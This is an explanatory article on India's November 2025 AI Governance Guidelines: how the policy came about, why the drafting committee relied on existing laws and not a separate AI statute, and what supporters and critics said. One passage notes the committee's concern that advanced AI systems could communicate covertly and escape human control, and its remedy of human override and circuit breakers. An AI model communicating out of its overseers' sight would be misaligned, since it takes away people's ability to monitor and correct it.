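# India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 and the choice not to write a separate AI law

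## How India moved from promising AI rules to issuing guidelines

On 5 November 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released the India AI Governance Guidelines, a non-binding framework for developing and using artificial intelligence. The drafting committee (the Committee), led by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, concluded that India did not "at this stage" need a separate AI law, meaning an act of Parliament written for AI and applying across sectors. The government's position changed during 2026, when ministers said that India does need such a law, but as of early December 2026 India has none.

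### The laws and bodies involved

MeitY leads on AI policy within the Indian government. Its main statute is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which covers online platforms and computer crime. Much of the Act depends on who counts as an "intermediary", which means anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record for somebody else. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* notes that this includes telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes. Section 79 gives intermediaries immunity for other people's unlawful content, provided they do not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it or modify it. A telephone network easily meets those conditions, but a chatbot may not, because it composes its own answers. MeitY has also used the Act to make binding rules, the IT Rules of 2021, which give platforms duties such as taking down unlawful material.

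Parliament adopted a second statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (the DPDP Act), in August 2023. It governs how organisations collect and process personal data, and its implementing rules were still pending when the Committee wrote. Sectoral regulators, which each supervise one industry, can also issue AI rules for their firms without waiting for Parliament. The Reserve Bank of India, for instance, supervises banks, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India supervises the securities markets.

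### Promises and denials, 2023 to 2024

Plans for AI rules took concrete form on 9 March 2023, when Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, presented the outline of a Digital India Act. The government had been discussing this replacement for the IT Act since 2022. The reason given at the presentation, according to Avasarala and Phillips's *Digital India Act* (2023), was that the internet had changed too much for the old law. It had many more users, many kinds of intermediary and more complex forms of harm. MeitY released its slides the next day, according to Inc42's *Digital India Act* (2023). The slides, titled *Proposed Digital India Act*, listed under online safety the "definition and regulation" of high-risk AI systems, through a legal and institutional framework for testing their quality. They also listed a right against automated decision-making. These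 were headings for a future bill that did not yet have statutory text.

Less than four weeks later, the senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, appeared to rule the idea out. In a written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, on 5 April 2023, he said the government "is not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", as Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023) reported the same day. Vaishnaw acknowledged ethical concerns and pointed to papers on responsible AI by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. But on 23 May Chandrasekhar held a second consultation and promised that the Digital India Act would deal strictly with high-risk AI and that a first draft would follow in early June, as Indian Broadcasting World's *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable innovation* (2023) reported.

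The two ministers' statements can be reconciled, since a chapter on high-risk systems inside a general internet law is not an "AI law", and a government can restrain harmful uses without regulating the technology's "growth". But a company trying to plan around both statements would have found the distinction slight. The bill stalled in any case. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, said in its comments on the January 2025 draft report that it had heard of no progress since the 2023 consultations.

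The work that led to the Guidelines began in the same year and was at first described as regulation. The government set up an Advisory Group of ministries under its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Sood, to develop what the government's IndiaAI portal calls an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". On 9 November 2023, MeitY formed a subcommittee on AI governance under Ravindran to do the detailed work.

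Before that subcommittee had published anything, the government took a much more forceful step. In March 2024 it issued an advisory, effective immediately, that told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models in India and to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and the spread of deepfakes. After sharp criticism, the government withdrew the advisory within weeks and replaced it with a new one, which was still in force that November. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) give the episode a prominent place in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, written for the think tank Carnegie India, and say the government had "oscillated" since 2022 between leaving AI alone and intervening directly.

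Mohanty and Sahu attribute this to the government having no single view. MeitY preferred a light touch, and one official told them that another agency's influence had led to the advisory. A member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had called in a report for "proactive regulatory intervention", and an official involved in AI policy complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. These accounts come from seventeen anonymous interviews. The claim about the other agency rests on one official's word, and MeitY had an obvious interest in disowning an unpopular order, but a divided government does fit the public record. Mohanty and Sahu also found wide agreement among the officials, companies and activists they consulted that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for now. Amlan Mohanty later joined the Committee, so the paper is a useful guide to what one of its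 members thought beforehand.

The government still gave mixed signals around the end of 2024. In December, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha that the government was "open to the idea" of a new AI law but that it would take a "lot of consensus", according to The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024). MeitY's review of the year listed developing AI regulation as a focus, according to the law firm Fox Mandal's *Harm Mitigation as the Core Regulatory Principle for AI Governance*. In January 2025, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said there was no hurry over either the Digital India Act or a regulatory framework for AI because existing law was sufficient for now, according to the Centre for Internet & Society's comments to the ministry.

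### The draft report of January 2025

MeitY published the subcommittee's draft, "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development", for consultation in early January 2025. Although the title already referred to guidelines, the subcommittee started from harm, writing that regulation "should aim to minimise the risk of harm". Storyboard18 used that line for the headline of its *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The draft set out eight principles, which USISPF's *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) summarised for American business, and it drew heavily on the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

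The subcommittee's passage on high-risk uses, which Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues quote at length in *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, bears most directly on whether to write a law. The subcommittee reasoned that an AI system's risk depends on where people use it as well as on what it can do. A system in a tightly regulated industry should therefore face that industry's existing laws before anyone asks whether new ones are necessary. But the subcommittee also warned against assuming that high-risk situations arise only in industries that already have a strict regulator, because regulators might not fully understand the risks and harm could spread from one sector to another. It therefore thought it "might be useful to start examining a baseline framework" for transparency and responsibility across all of AI.

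To support this, it proposed an inter-ministerial committee to coordinate policy, with members from inside and outside government, and a technical secretariat within MeitY to advise the committee. The secretariat would run a database of AI incidents, including malfunctions, discriminatory results and breaches of privacy. According to Hindustan Times' *Government panel suggests AI incident* (2025), public bodies would have to report incidents from the start, while companies would do so voluntarily. The secretariat would also seek voluntary commitments from industry, such as regular transparency reports and outside testing of models.

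The subcommittee was also keen on techno-legal measures, which build legal requirements into the design of technical systems. One example is a watermark that identifies a picture as AI-generated. A more ambitious idea was to give every participant in the AI supply chain a permanent digital identity, so that investigators could trace who was responsible for a harm. Dadhich and colleagues doubted that this would work because the subcommittee's only precedent, a MeitY scheme for recording consent to data sharing, was never meant to trace responsibility for harm.

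The subcommittee's draft did not propose a separate AI law, and it advised against giving either of its proposed new bodies statutory powers at that stage. It therefore does not support the account that the government planned an AI law and dropped it between January and November 2025. Some readers did see the draft as the beginning of regulation. Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines* called it a roadmap to regulate AI, and Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, thought that several of its recommendations might depart from the government's light-touch approach if carried out. They had some grounds, since the subcommittee also wanted a group to advise MeitY on what to put into the Digital India Act.

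### The Committee of July 2025

MeitY extended the consultation deadline from 27 January to 27 February and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 it formed the Committee to review them and prepare the final text. Ravindran chaired it too, and at least two other members had also served on the subcommittee: Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank for the Indian software industry.

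The Guidelines list eleven people. Besides those three and Mohanty, by then a fellow at NITI Aayog, they were Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal; Kalika Bali, a Microsoft Research India researcher who also advised the government's IndiaAI programme; and five officials from MeitY, IndiaAI and the telecoms department, the most senior of whom was Abhishek Singh, who ran IndiaAI. None came from a sectoral regulator or a digital-rights group. Several members had already published on the subject, and the Committee's references include Mohanty and Sahu's paper, an essay by Matthan and an iSPIRT note on techno-legal regulation.

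Its mandate was to draw on existing research, review Indian law, study what other countries were doing and develop suitable guidelines. It did not include drafting a bill. Under the terms of reference, the framework had to promote innovation and adoption while mitigating risk, and come with a rationale based on local conditions. The terms also required practical guidance to make business easier and Indian firms more competitive, and principles that sectoral regulators could apply.

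### What changed between the draft and the final text

| | Draft, January 2025 | Guidelines, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Eight, with the OECD's as a main source | Seven "sutras", adapted from a Reserve Bank of India committee's report of August 2025 |
| Coordinating body | Inter-ministerial committee with some non-government members | AI Governance Group (AIGG) of ministries, regulators and public advisory bodies |
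| Technical advice | Secretariat inside MeitY | Expert committee, together with the new AI Safety Institute |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for public bodies at first, voluntary for companies | Encouraged for everyone, without the threat of penalties |
| Legislation | Group to advise on the Digital India Act | Targeted amendments to existing laws; new laws in the long term, as risks emerge |
| Promoting adoption | No separate recommendation | Cheaper computing power, tax rebates for small firms, training |

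The last row shows the change of emphasis best. The first two of the Committee's six groups of recommendations deal with infrastructure and skills. The Committee explained one of the seven sutras, "Innovation over Restraint", as meaning that responsible innovation should, other things being equal, come before "cautionary restraint". It also told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing conditions unless they considered them necessary. This comes close to rejecting the March 2024 advisory, which the Committee did not mention.

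The Guidelines also put less emphasis than the draft on risks that cross from one sector to another. Their general approach is for each sector's regulator to govern applications of AI, with the AIGG coordinating between regulators. Baseline requirements for everyone could still come later. As the industry matures, some voluntary measures may become compulsory, and sectoral regulators would then enforce them.

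The Guidelines kept most of the January draft's proposals under new names but changed its priorities. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), saw them as building on the draft and putting its recommendations into operation. The Hindu, in *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), described a "significantly changed" text that had dropped much of the OECD and NITI Aayog material underlying the draft. The Committee also went further towards legal change than the draft on one point. The subcommittee had only observed that AI providers could not count on the immunity that intermediaries enjoy, and Hindustan Times noted at the time that this was not a recommendation. The Committee said outright that the government should amend the IT Act to settle how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them.

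### The launch

Sood unveiled the Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Krishnan said at the event that the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The event was one of a series leading up to the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting Delhi was to host in February 2026. The Press Information Bureau presented the Guidelines again in a document dated 15 February 2026, which is probably why some later accounts give that month as the release date.

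Ravindran told reporters that the Committee had avoided the word "regulation" in the name because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption". Krishnan described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation", which Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* quoted unenthusiastically.

Even then, the ministry was consulting separately on an amendment to the IT Rules that would require social media platforms to label AI-generated content. When reporters asked Krishnan about rumours of an AI law, he said there were no immediate plans for one but the government would act swiftly if the need became urgent, The Hindu reported.

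## The committee's case for relying on existing laws

The Committee's main conclusion in the Guidelines was that laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime can govern uses of AI, so "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". It based this on "the current assessment of risks". The conclusion therefore applied to late 2025 and could change with new evidence about risk. In the text that MeitY published, the Committee also made it conditional on authorities enforcing the existing laws promptly and consistently.

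### The argument against a separate law

The Committee compared AI to electricity, biotechnology and nuclear energy, and considered it neither good nor bad in itself. It wanted sectoral regulators to govern how people use AI, and the government not to regulate the underlying technology. For example, the Reserve Bank would oversee AI in lending, and the health authorities would oversee AI in diagnosis. One practical advantage is that a banking supervisor already understands credit decisions and has power over banks. Several regulators had already begun this work when the Committee wrote. The Reserve Bank's 2022 guidelines on digital lending require transparency and accountability in automated decisions, and the Indian Council of Medical Research expects developers of medical AI to audit it for bias and submit it to independent ethics review.

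The Committee also argued that much of the harm people fear from AI is already unlawful. A ban on fraud applies whatever tool the fraudster uses. One annexure matches seven kinds of harm to existing statutes. For example, a company's misleading claims about its AI service come under the Consumer Protection Act, and a trader's use of algorithms to distort the market comes under securities law. Some of the matches are loose. For discrimination by AI recruitment tools, the Committee listed four statutes, which deal with disability, transgender people, wages, and historically oppressed castes and tribes. A candidate rejected because of age would have no obvious remedy under those statutes, but the Committee claimed only that existing laws can address "many" of the risks.

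The Committee also said that India needed to collect data on AI harms in the country before it could build a suitable risk framework. It sorted the risks into six categories: malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic disruption, loss of control, and threats to national security, but gave no figures for how often any of these harms occurs in India. Without such data, anyone drafting a statutory list of high-risk systems in 2025 would have had to guess or borrow a list from abroad.

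The Committee also worried about burdening firms too early. It found that telecoms, media, pharmaceuticals and manufacturing were adopting AI quickly, but that agriculture, education, healthcare and public services were behind. It hoped that voluntary measures would build trust without "burdensome regulations during the nascent stage" of the industry. This concern is a judgement, because the Committee did not estimate what compliance would cost or how much adoption it would prevent. The concern also applies more to some AI laws than to others. In a survey of thirteen other jurisdictions, the Committee recorded that the European Union, South Korea and Japan had adopted AI statutes, and that Japan's relied on non-binding guidelines and voluntary compliance. It did not discuss whether India could pass a similarly light law.

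Finally, the Committee thought that India could wait and still adopt binding rules later. Voluntary measures would show regulators which rules were worth making compulsory. If that is right, legislating too early is a worse mistake than legislating too late, because a government can add a missing law more easily than it can undo the effects of a bad one. But waiting makes sense only if the harm done in the meantime is tolerable and somebody is keeping track of it.

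### "Innovation over Restraint"

When the evidence does not settle whether to restrict a use of AI, the Committee defaults to the sutra "Innovation over Restraint". The phrase comes from the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report*, which a committee on AI in finance published in August 2025. Four of that committee's eight members (Ravindran, Ghosh, Singh and Matthan) also served on the MeitY Committee, and both texts use the same central sentence, including the proviso "all other things being equal".

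Read literally, that sentence applies only when other things are equal, so it gives a regulator no reason to accept a more dangerous product because it is new. But regulators seldom know whether other things are equal, especially when they lack evidence of harm, so in practice the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

The MeitY Committee took a principle written for finance, where a strong supervisor can inspect and penalise firms, and applied it to every sector. It added that governance frameworks should "actively encourage adoption". It also softened the sutra on accountability. The Reserve Bank of India's committee had held the firm that deploys an AI system fully accountable for the results, whereas the MeitY Committee wanted to assign accountability according to each party's function, the risk of harm and the due diligence required. At the launch, Sood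 described the spirit of the framework as "Do No Harm", according to the Press Information Bureau. That phrase is not one of the seven sutras, although the last of them calls for safeguards to minimise harm.

### Existing law applied to a deepfake

The Committee's leading example of a harm that existing law covers is impersonation by deepfake. A fraudster might, for example, imitate a finance director's face and voice on a video call and persuade an employee to transfer money. For such cases, the Committee relied on the IT Act and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), India's criminal code.

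The most direct provision is section 66D of the IT Act. Anyone who "cheats by personation" using a communication device or computer resource faces up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, according to lawx.in's *Section 66D of The Information Technology Act, 2000*. Section 319(2) of the BNS covers cheating by personation by any means and carries up to five years in prison. The person impersonated can be real or imaginary, according to ApniLaw's *Section 319 BNS*, so a fraudster who invented a director would be guilty too. Both offences require cheating, which in Indian law roughly means deceiving somebody into handing over property or acting in a way that causes them harm. The fraudster on the video call clearly meets that test.

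Making the video may also be forgery. Section 336 of the BNS covers false electronic records made to injure someone or commit fraud. The maximum sentence is two years, or seven if the forger meant to use the record for cheating, according to caseon.in's *336. Forgery*. The Committee's annexure cites the wrong subsections for the more serious offence, which is in subsection 3. The Committee did not mention section 66C of the IT Act, on identity theft, which might also apply. That section covers dishonest use of another person's password, electronic signature or "any other unique identification feature", according to the text in the legal database of UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. A court would have to decide whether a face or a voice is such a feature.

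A deepfake may still break the law even if it isn't used to cheat anyone out of money. The Committee pointed to the BNS provisions on defamation, for fakes that damage someone's reputation, and on obscene material. Under section 79 of the IT Act and the IT Rules, platforms must also take down unlawful deepfakes.

The law therefore applies to the person who makes or uses the fake and, to some extent, to the platform that carries it. It is much less clear that the law applies to the company whose software generated the video, if that company did not intend to deceive. The criminal provisions also apply only after somebody has committed the offence, and the police still have to identify the offender. The Committee called harmful deepfakes "a growing menace to society", wanted experts to develop standards for authenticating content, and asked the AIGG to consider further legal measures if necessary.

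### Software that could reveal the sex of a foetus

The Committee found a clearer gap in the law against sex-selective abortion. The Parliament of India's *Pre-Conception & Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, 1994*, which it later amended, allows prenatal diagnosis for purposes such as finding genetic diseases and congenital abnormalities, but not for finding out whether the foetus is male or female. The Act works by controlling clinics, machines and people:

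- Only registered clinics and laboratories may carry out prenatal diagnosis, and their staff must have the prescribed qualifications (section 3).
- Nobody may sell an ultrasound machine, or other equipment capable of detecting the sex of a foetus, to an unregistered buyer (section 3B).
- Nobody may tell the pregnant woman or her relatives the sex of the foetus "by words, signs or in any other manner" (section 5).
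- Nobody may conduct prenatal diagnostic techniques in order to determine the sex (section 6).

Suppose a registered clinic scans a pregnant woman for a legitimate reason and gives her the images without telling her the fetus's sex. A relative uploads them to an app, which identifies the sex. The clinic has complied with the Act. The app's developer has not sold a scanner and may never have dealt with a clinic. Section 5 is broadly worded, so a prosecutor could argue that the developer is a "person" who has communicated the sex. But none of these provisions mentions software, and the Act defines a prenatal diagnostic test as ultrasonography or the analysis of substances such as blood, tissue and amniotic fluid. It is unclear whether reading an existing image counts as such a test.

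The Committee did not analyse the Act in this detail. It said the government should review the Act because people could enable unlawful sex selection by misusing AI models that read radiology images. The example shows that existing law can miss a serious harm, but it also supports the Committee's case for targeted amendments, because Parliament could close the gap by changing a few definitions in the Act. A general AI law might well not mention foetal sex.

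Software could also help enforce the ban. An association that claims to represent nearly 15,000 hospitals wants AI ultrasound software that hides the sex of the foetus, ThePrint reported. It hopes trained technicians could then do scans in towns and rural areas that lack radiologists. The Committee favours techno-legal measures of this kind, but the software would not stop someone from running a different program on images from an ordinary machine.

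### Other gaps the Committee admitted

The Committee accepted that the IT Act, which is more than two decades old, fits AI badly. It is unclear which of the Act's categories, such as "intermediary" and "publisher", apply to the developer or deployer of an AI system. The Committee doubted that section 79's immunity covers many systems that generate content. A company without that immunity would not automatically be liable, because a claimant or prosecutor would still have to show that it had broken some other law. The Committee also said the liability of developers and deployers who neglect their due-diligence duties under the Act needed more thought.

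The argument for relying on existing laws was harder to make for data protection. The Committee cited the DPDP Act as the law governing the use of personal data to train models without consent. But the Act, as the Committee acknowledged, was not yet in force, so its consent requirements did not bind anyone. Once the Act takes effect, its exemptions might still allow companies to train models on personal data that is already public. The Committee listed the scope of those exemptions as an unresolved question, along with whether a company can limit data to a stated purpose, as the Act requires, when it is building a system with many possible uses.

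The Committee observed that the copyright exceptions in Indian law cover private, non-commercial use and may not cover much of modern AI training. It favoured letting developers mine text and data while protecting copyright holders, but left the details to a separate government committee that had been studying the issue since April 2025. Such an amendment would loosen the law for AI companies, so "targeted amendments" in the Guidelines can mean removing obstacles to AI as well as closing gaps in protection.

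The Committee was relying on regulators to enforce existing laws, but it acknowledged that public officials often lack the technical grounding to manage AI risks, and that regulators do not fully understand how the companies in the AI supply chain relate to one another. A law against a given harm is of little use if the responsible regulator cannot recognise a violation. The Committee also called for an urgent and comprehensive review of Indian law to find further gaps. It decided against a separate AI law before anyone had done that review, which is defensible only because it limited the decision to "this stage".

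### How the scheme would work

The Committee wanted graded liability, with a company's responsibility depending on its function, the risk it could anticipate and the care it took. The Committee did not say how to weigh these factors or who would compensate a victim when several companies had contributed to the harm. It also noted a Reserve Bank of India committee's call for a "tolerant" attitude to first failures in finance, but left out an important part of it. Under that proposal, banks would always have to compensate customers for their losses. The tolerance would apply only to penalties from the supervisor, and only if the bank had taken precautions such as audits and incident reporting. Repeated breaches or gross negligence would end the tolerance.

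For most other risks, companies would begin with voluntary commitments. A low-risk application might need only a transparency report and a way for users to complain, while systems in health or finance might need more safeguards. To encourage companies to make these commitments, the Committee suggested official certification, technical help, venture capital, and access to regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, firms can test products with some legal immunity if they publish what they tested and what risks they saw. The Committee also expected pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings.

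The scheme is only partly voluntary. The Committee recommended that the government make complaint procedures mandatory and impose duties on developers and deployers in proportion to risk. In December, the Press Information Bureau (2025) stated that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". The Guidelines are not binding, so any enforceable restriction has to come from a statute or a sectoral regulator.

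The Committee hoped that techno-legal measures would make compliance partly automatic. Its main example was a version of India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, in which digital tokens record a person's consent to sharing data. In AI training, these tokens could show which personal data a developer had permission to use. The Committee conceded that the privacy technology might make models perform worse and would do little about harm a model causes after training. It was also cautious about watermarks, which malicious users can evade.

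A national incident database would supply the missing evidence. It would draw on local databases that regulators and other authorised bodies could run in a common format. Reports would be confidential and penalty-free, on the theory that companies would otherwise hide their failures. Organisations would still have to report cybersecurity incidents, including those that involve AI systems in critical infrastructure, to CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, within six hours. For other harms, the government would learn mainly what companies and individuals chose to report, so a low count would be weak evidence that AI was safe.

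The AI Governance Group (AIGG) would coordinate this work as a permanent body under the Principal Scientific Adviser. The Committee wanted the group to be small, although it suggested five ministries and departments, at least seven regulators and similar bodies, and NITI Aayog as members. A Technology & Policy Expert Committee would advise it on new capabilities, risks and gaps in the law. The AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and represent India in international safety networks. Sectoral regulators would keep their enforcement powers.

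The Committee also addressed loss of control over AI systems, including the possibility that advanced systems could communicate with one another covertly. It recommended that people be able to review and override AI outputs at critical decision points. For systems that act too quickly for human review, such as those used in high-speed trading, it suggested circuit breakers and other automatic limits. It also wanted regular testing, monitoring and audit trails in critical sectors. The Committee used the word "require" for human oversight in sensitive sectors, but did not specify which systems would need it.

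### The action plan

| Term | Main steps |
|---|---|
| Short | Set up the AIGG and its expert committee; develop an Indian risk framework; review the law and propose amendments; adopt voluntary commitments; work out liability rules; publish a circular listing the laws that apply to AI; prepare the incident database |
| Medium | Publish common standards; start running the incident database; amend laws where necessary; test regulatory sandboxes in high-risk areas |
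| Long | Keep the framework under review; adopt new laws to deal with emerging risks and capabilities; plan for future scenarios |

The Committee gave no dates for the three terms. The only specific timetable it offered was a suggestion that MeitY might publish a schedule, within nine to twelve months, for ensuring compliance with the accountability measures that support voluntary commitments. It also did not say what kind of evidence, or how much harm, should lead to new laws. Those laws need not include a separate AI law, since a statute on one problem, such as deepfakes, would also fit the description. But the Committee did not rule one out, and a government could later write one without rejecting the Committee's reasoning.

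## Supporters, critics and the points on which they disagree

Two days after the launch, Nasscom, the trade association of India's IT industry, called the Guidelines' sentence on not needing a separate AI law a "near-verbatim reflection of our position" (IANS, *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control*, 2025). Nasscom wanted the government to learn from actual incidents, avoid regulating hypothetical harms, and try targeted amendments before considering a new law. It also praised the plan to coordinate policy without an over-centralised regulator (PTI, *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom*, 2025). BSA (2025), the software companies' lobby, welcomed the Guidelines too.

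Two Committee members defended their work in their own names. In *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, Matthan (2025) was glad that a "pro-innovation tilt" had become the hallmark of Indian policy, but noted that the guidelines were only recommendations, which the government could carry out as it saw fit. Mohanty told Murali Krishnan (2025) of Deutsche Welle, in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, that India favours self-regulation, which gives developers more freedom than the strict, risk-based obligations of the EU's AI Act. Two software founders agreed. Paul Emmanuel thought AI was still in its "dial-up internet era", too early for roadblocks, and Yash Shah compared the European approach to airport security and the Indian one to the quicker checks at a metro station.

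Others treated the Guidelines as a trial. Mint's editorial *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) called them a pragmatic step whose efficacy "will reveal if we need a dedicated AI bill". Singal (2026), in *How India is trying to balance innovation and safety*, expected a clear statute to become unavoidable as high-risk uses spread. This view is hard to apply because the Committee never said what result would count as failure.

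Critics doubted that the Guidelines offered much to try out. Amber Sinha wrote in Tech Policy Press that, apart from giving the government a framework to present at the February summit, they "do not achieve much". The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital-rights group, credited the Committee with building state capacity and improving the language on certifying content. But in an essay republished by The Wire as *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, it wrote that the industrial strategy was more complete than the rights framework that should accompany it. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the research firm Digital Futures Lab, told Murali Krishnan that the Committee had ignored job losses, market concentration, and psychological and environmental harm. Pandey (2026), in *India's Soft Law Approach Towards AI Governance*, found gaps in accountability, enforcement and the protection of rights.

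Some sceptics of self-regulation did not want a large AI statute. One academic whom Mohanty and Sahu consulted in 2024 wanted "more guidelines, less hard-coded legislation". But academics in the same interviews wanted regulators to step in where AI could cause irreversible harm or violate fundamental rights. Much of the dispute is therefore about who should have which binding duties, and an amendment to an existing act could create some of them.

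### Discrimination and wrongful denial of welfare

The case for relying on existing law looks simple when the harm is discrimination. *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (Internet Governance Project, 2025), a comment on the January draft, argues that gender discrimination is already illegal in India, so anyone who can prove that an AI application discriminates can challenge it.

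Discrimination by an AI system is hard to prove. A woman rejected by a hiring system needs to know how it treated other applicants, and the company has that information. IFF objected that the Committee had not proposed mandatory tests for unequal effects on protected groups, or protection against proxy discrimination, in which a system relies on something like an address that correlates with caste. Information about public systems is also hard to get. According to IFF, the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request government records, was weakened by the DPDP Act and does not cover projects run through private non-profit bodies, such as the airport face-recognition scheme DigiYatra.

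Critics cite a concrete case from welfare. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) recounts how a widow in Hyderabad lost her family's subsidised rice because a computer system, Samagra Vedika, had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The state of Telangana dropped thousands of families in this way and left them to prove that they were poor enough to qualify. Pattanaik says that no law required officials to explain the decision or review it.

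A defender of existing law could answer that the constitution already guarantees equality and that courts can overturn unlawful state decisions. But a lawsuit starts after a family has stopped receiving rice, and families that depend on rations can seldom afford to sue. Pattanaik objects that officials have no duty to meet before they cut off someone's rations.

MeitY's answer to algorithmic bias was mostly technical. The ministry told the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it was investing in Indian tools, frameworks and guidelines, according to the committee's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The ministry had chosen eight research projects, including one on bias in healthcare systems and one on open-source tools for auditing algorithms. The budget for this "Safe & Trusted AI" work was about 205 million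 rupees over five years, or 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission's total. Such tools could help a regulator find bias, but they give the widow in Hyderabad no right to have her case reviewed.

Some of the critics' examples support the Committee. Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, mentions a 19-year-old student in Faridabad who died by suicide after somebody allegedly blackmailed him with deepfake images. Blackmail is already a crime, so this is an argument for better policing. Sinha complained that the Committee blamed weak enforcement but offered little to improve it. It is too early to judge on privacy because, as The Regulatory Review's *Why India Needs a Concrete AI Policy Framework* observed, the authorities have only recently begun to enforce the DPDP Act.

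A record of actual claims would settle much of this disagreement if it showed how many people who were wrongly denied a job, a loan or a ration got a remedy, under which law, and after how long. If valid claims kept failing because claimants could not obtain the data, India would need a duty to disclose it, which Parliament could add to existing statutes.

### Voluntary commitments without penalties

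Mohanty cautiously supported the Committee's reliance on voluntary measures. In a 2025 paper based on interviews with more than a dozen experts, he wrote that self-regulation is "unlikely to work unless adequate market incentives are built in". He considered money the most important incentive, and suggested the government make voluntary commitments a condition of public contracts and IndiaAI grants. He also reported a tacit understanding that the government would impose binding rules if self-regulation failed. He thought chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would probably need binding rules in any case.

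On this account, firms behave well because they want contracts or a good reputation, or because they fear a law. That is plausible, but it makes the commitments less voluntary than they sound, since a small company that depends on government contracts can hardly refuse to sign. Some executives told Mohanty that they would take part only if the schemes were purely voluntary and unenforceable. Others complained of "commitment fatigue" from the many codes they had already signed.

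Malhotra, a researcher at Digital Futures Lab, looked at how earlier promises had turned out. Her best comparison is the pledges that American AI companies made to the White House. MIT Technology Review found in 2024 that the companies had made progress on watermarking and red-teaming (having testers try to make a system misbehave), but little on consumer protection, the use of personal data without consent, or environmental damage. This suggests that companies keep the promises that suit their engineers and neglect those that would constrain the business, although one set of pledges in another country is a small sample.

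Her Indian examples are weaker. She cites corruption at the Medical Council of India, accounting fraud at the software company Satyam, and the bank fraud involving the jeweller Nirav Modi. But the Medical Council was a statutory body, and the two frauds broke laws that carried heavy penalties, so these cases show that oversight can fail even when a statute is in place.

Malhotra thought voluntary commitments might work in a competitive market, with clear public goals for innovation, mandatory public reporting of incidents, independent audits, and real redress for people who are harmed. The first condition is already in doubt, because India's competition authority has found that a few large companies dominate several levels of the AI industry. Mandatory reporting and independent audits would probably require the kind of binding rules that the Committee hoped to postpone.

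There are some signs that companies are changing their conduct. Two months after the guidelines were launched, executives told Singal that they were adapting their products. Tech Mahindra, an IT services company, said it was improving its records of where training data came from and building logging and human oversight into its systems. Gnani.ai, which makes models for Indian languages, said it was adding more structured documentation to its safety tests. These are the companies' own accounts, given to a business magazine, and Tech Mahindra singled out banking and healthcare, where customers and regulators may demand such features anyway.

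A fair test would have outside auditors examine firms that made commitments and similar firms that did not, both before and after the commitments. The most informative commitments would be those that cost a firm money, such as withdrawing a profitable but biased product.

### The cost of a statute to Indian firms

Supporters usually argue that the Guidelines let companies deploy AI faster. In his interview with Murali Krishnan, Shah said that a financial start-up in Bengaluru that wants to use AI to decide whom to lend to could deploy its model faster under India's voluntary safeguards than under the EU's mandatory risk classification. He may well be right that there would be less paperwork, but he did not say how much faster it would be, and lending is an awkward example because the Reserve Bank already imposes binding rules on digital lenders. His other example, a company trying out personalised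 lessons, supports the argument better.

Krishnan also cited a Boston Consulting Group finding that 92% of Indian employees in customer service, operations and production use AI at work, against a global average of 72%. Indian firms have adopted AI quickly without a separate law, but the figure does not show that they did so because there was no law, and adoption this strong might continue under some regulation.

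The best evidence on cost comes from the analytics firm Fractal, which expects to pay more under the voluntary scheme. Its head of AI governance, Subeer Sehgal, told Singal that "costs will go up" because of safety testing, audits and computing power for evaluations. He expected a moderate increase, partly offset by government-subsidised processors and shared datasets. If responsible firms will bear these costs anyway, a law would add only burdens such as filings, legal advice and the risk of fines. It would add more for firms that would otherwise skip the tests, and making them test is partly the purpose of a law.

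The other side has no numbers either. One scholar told Mohanty and Sahu that the claim about regulation stifling innovation was a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies. Academics also worried that strict rules might cut off their access to AI systems for research. Pattanaik argues that an act of Parliament would be more predictable because it changes more slowly than rules from a single ministry, which are easy to issue and easy to reverse, as companies learned from the March 2024 advisory. For a company planning several years ahead, that predictability could be worth some compliance costs, provided the act is clear.

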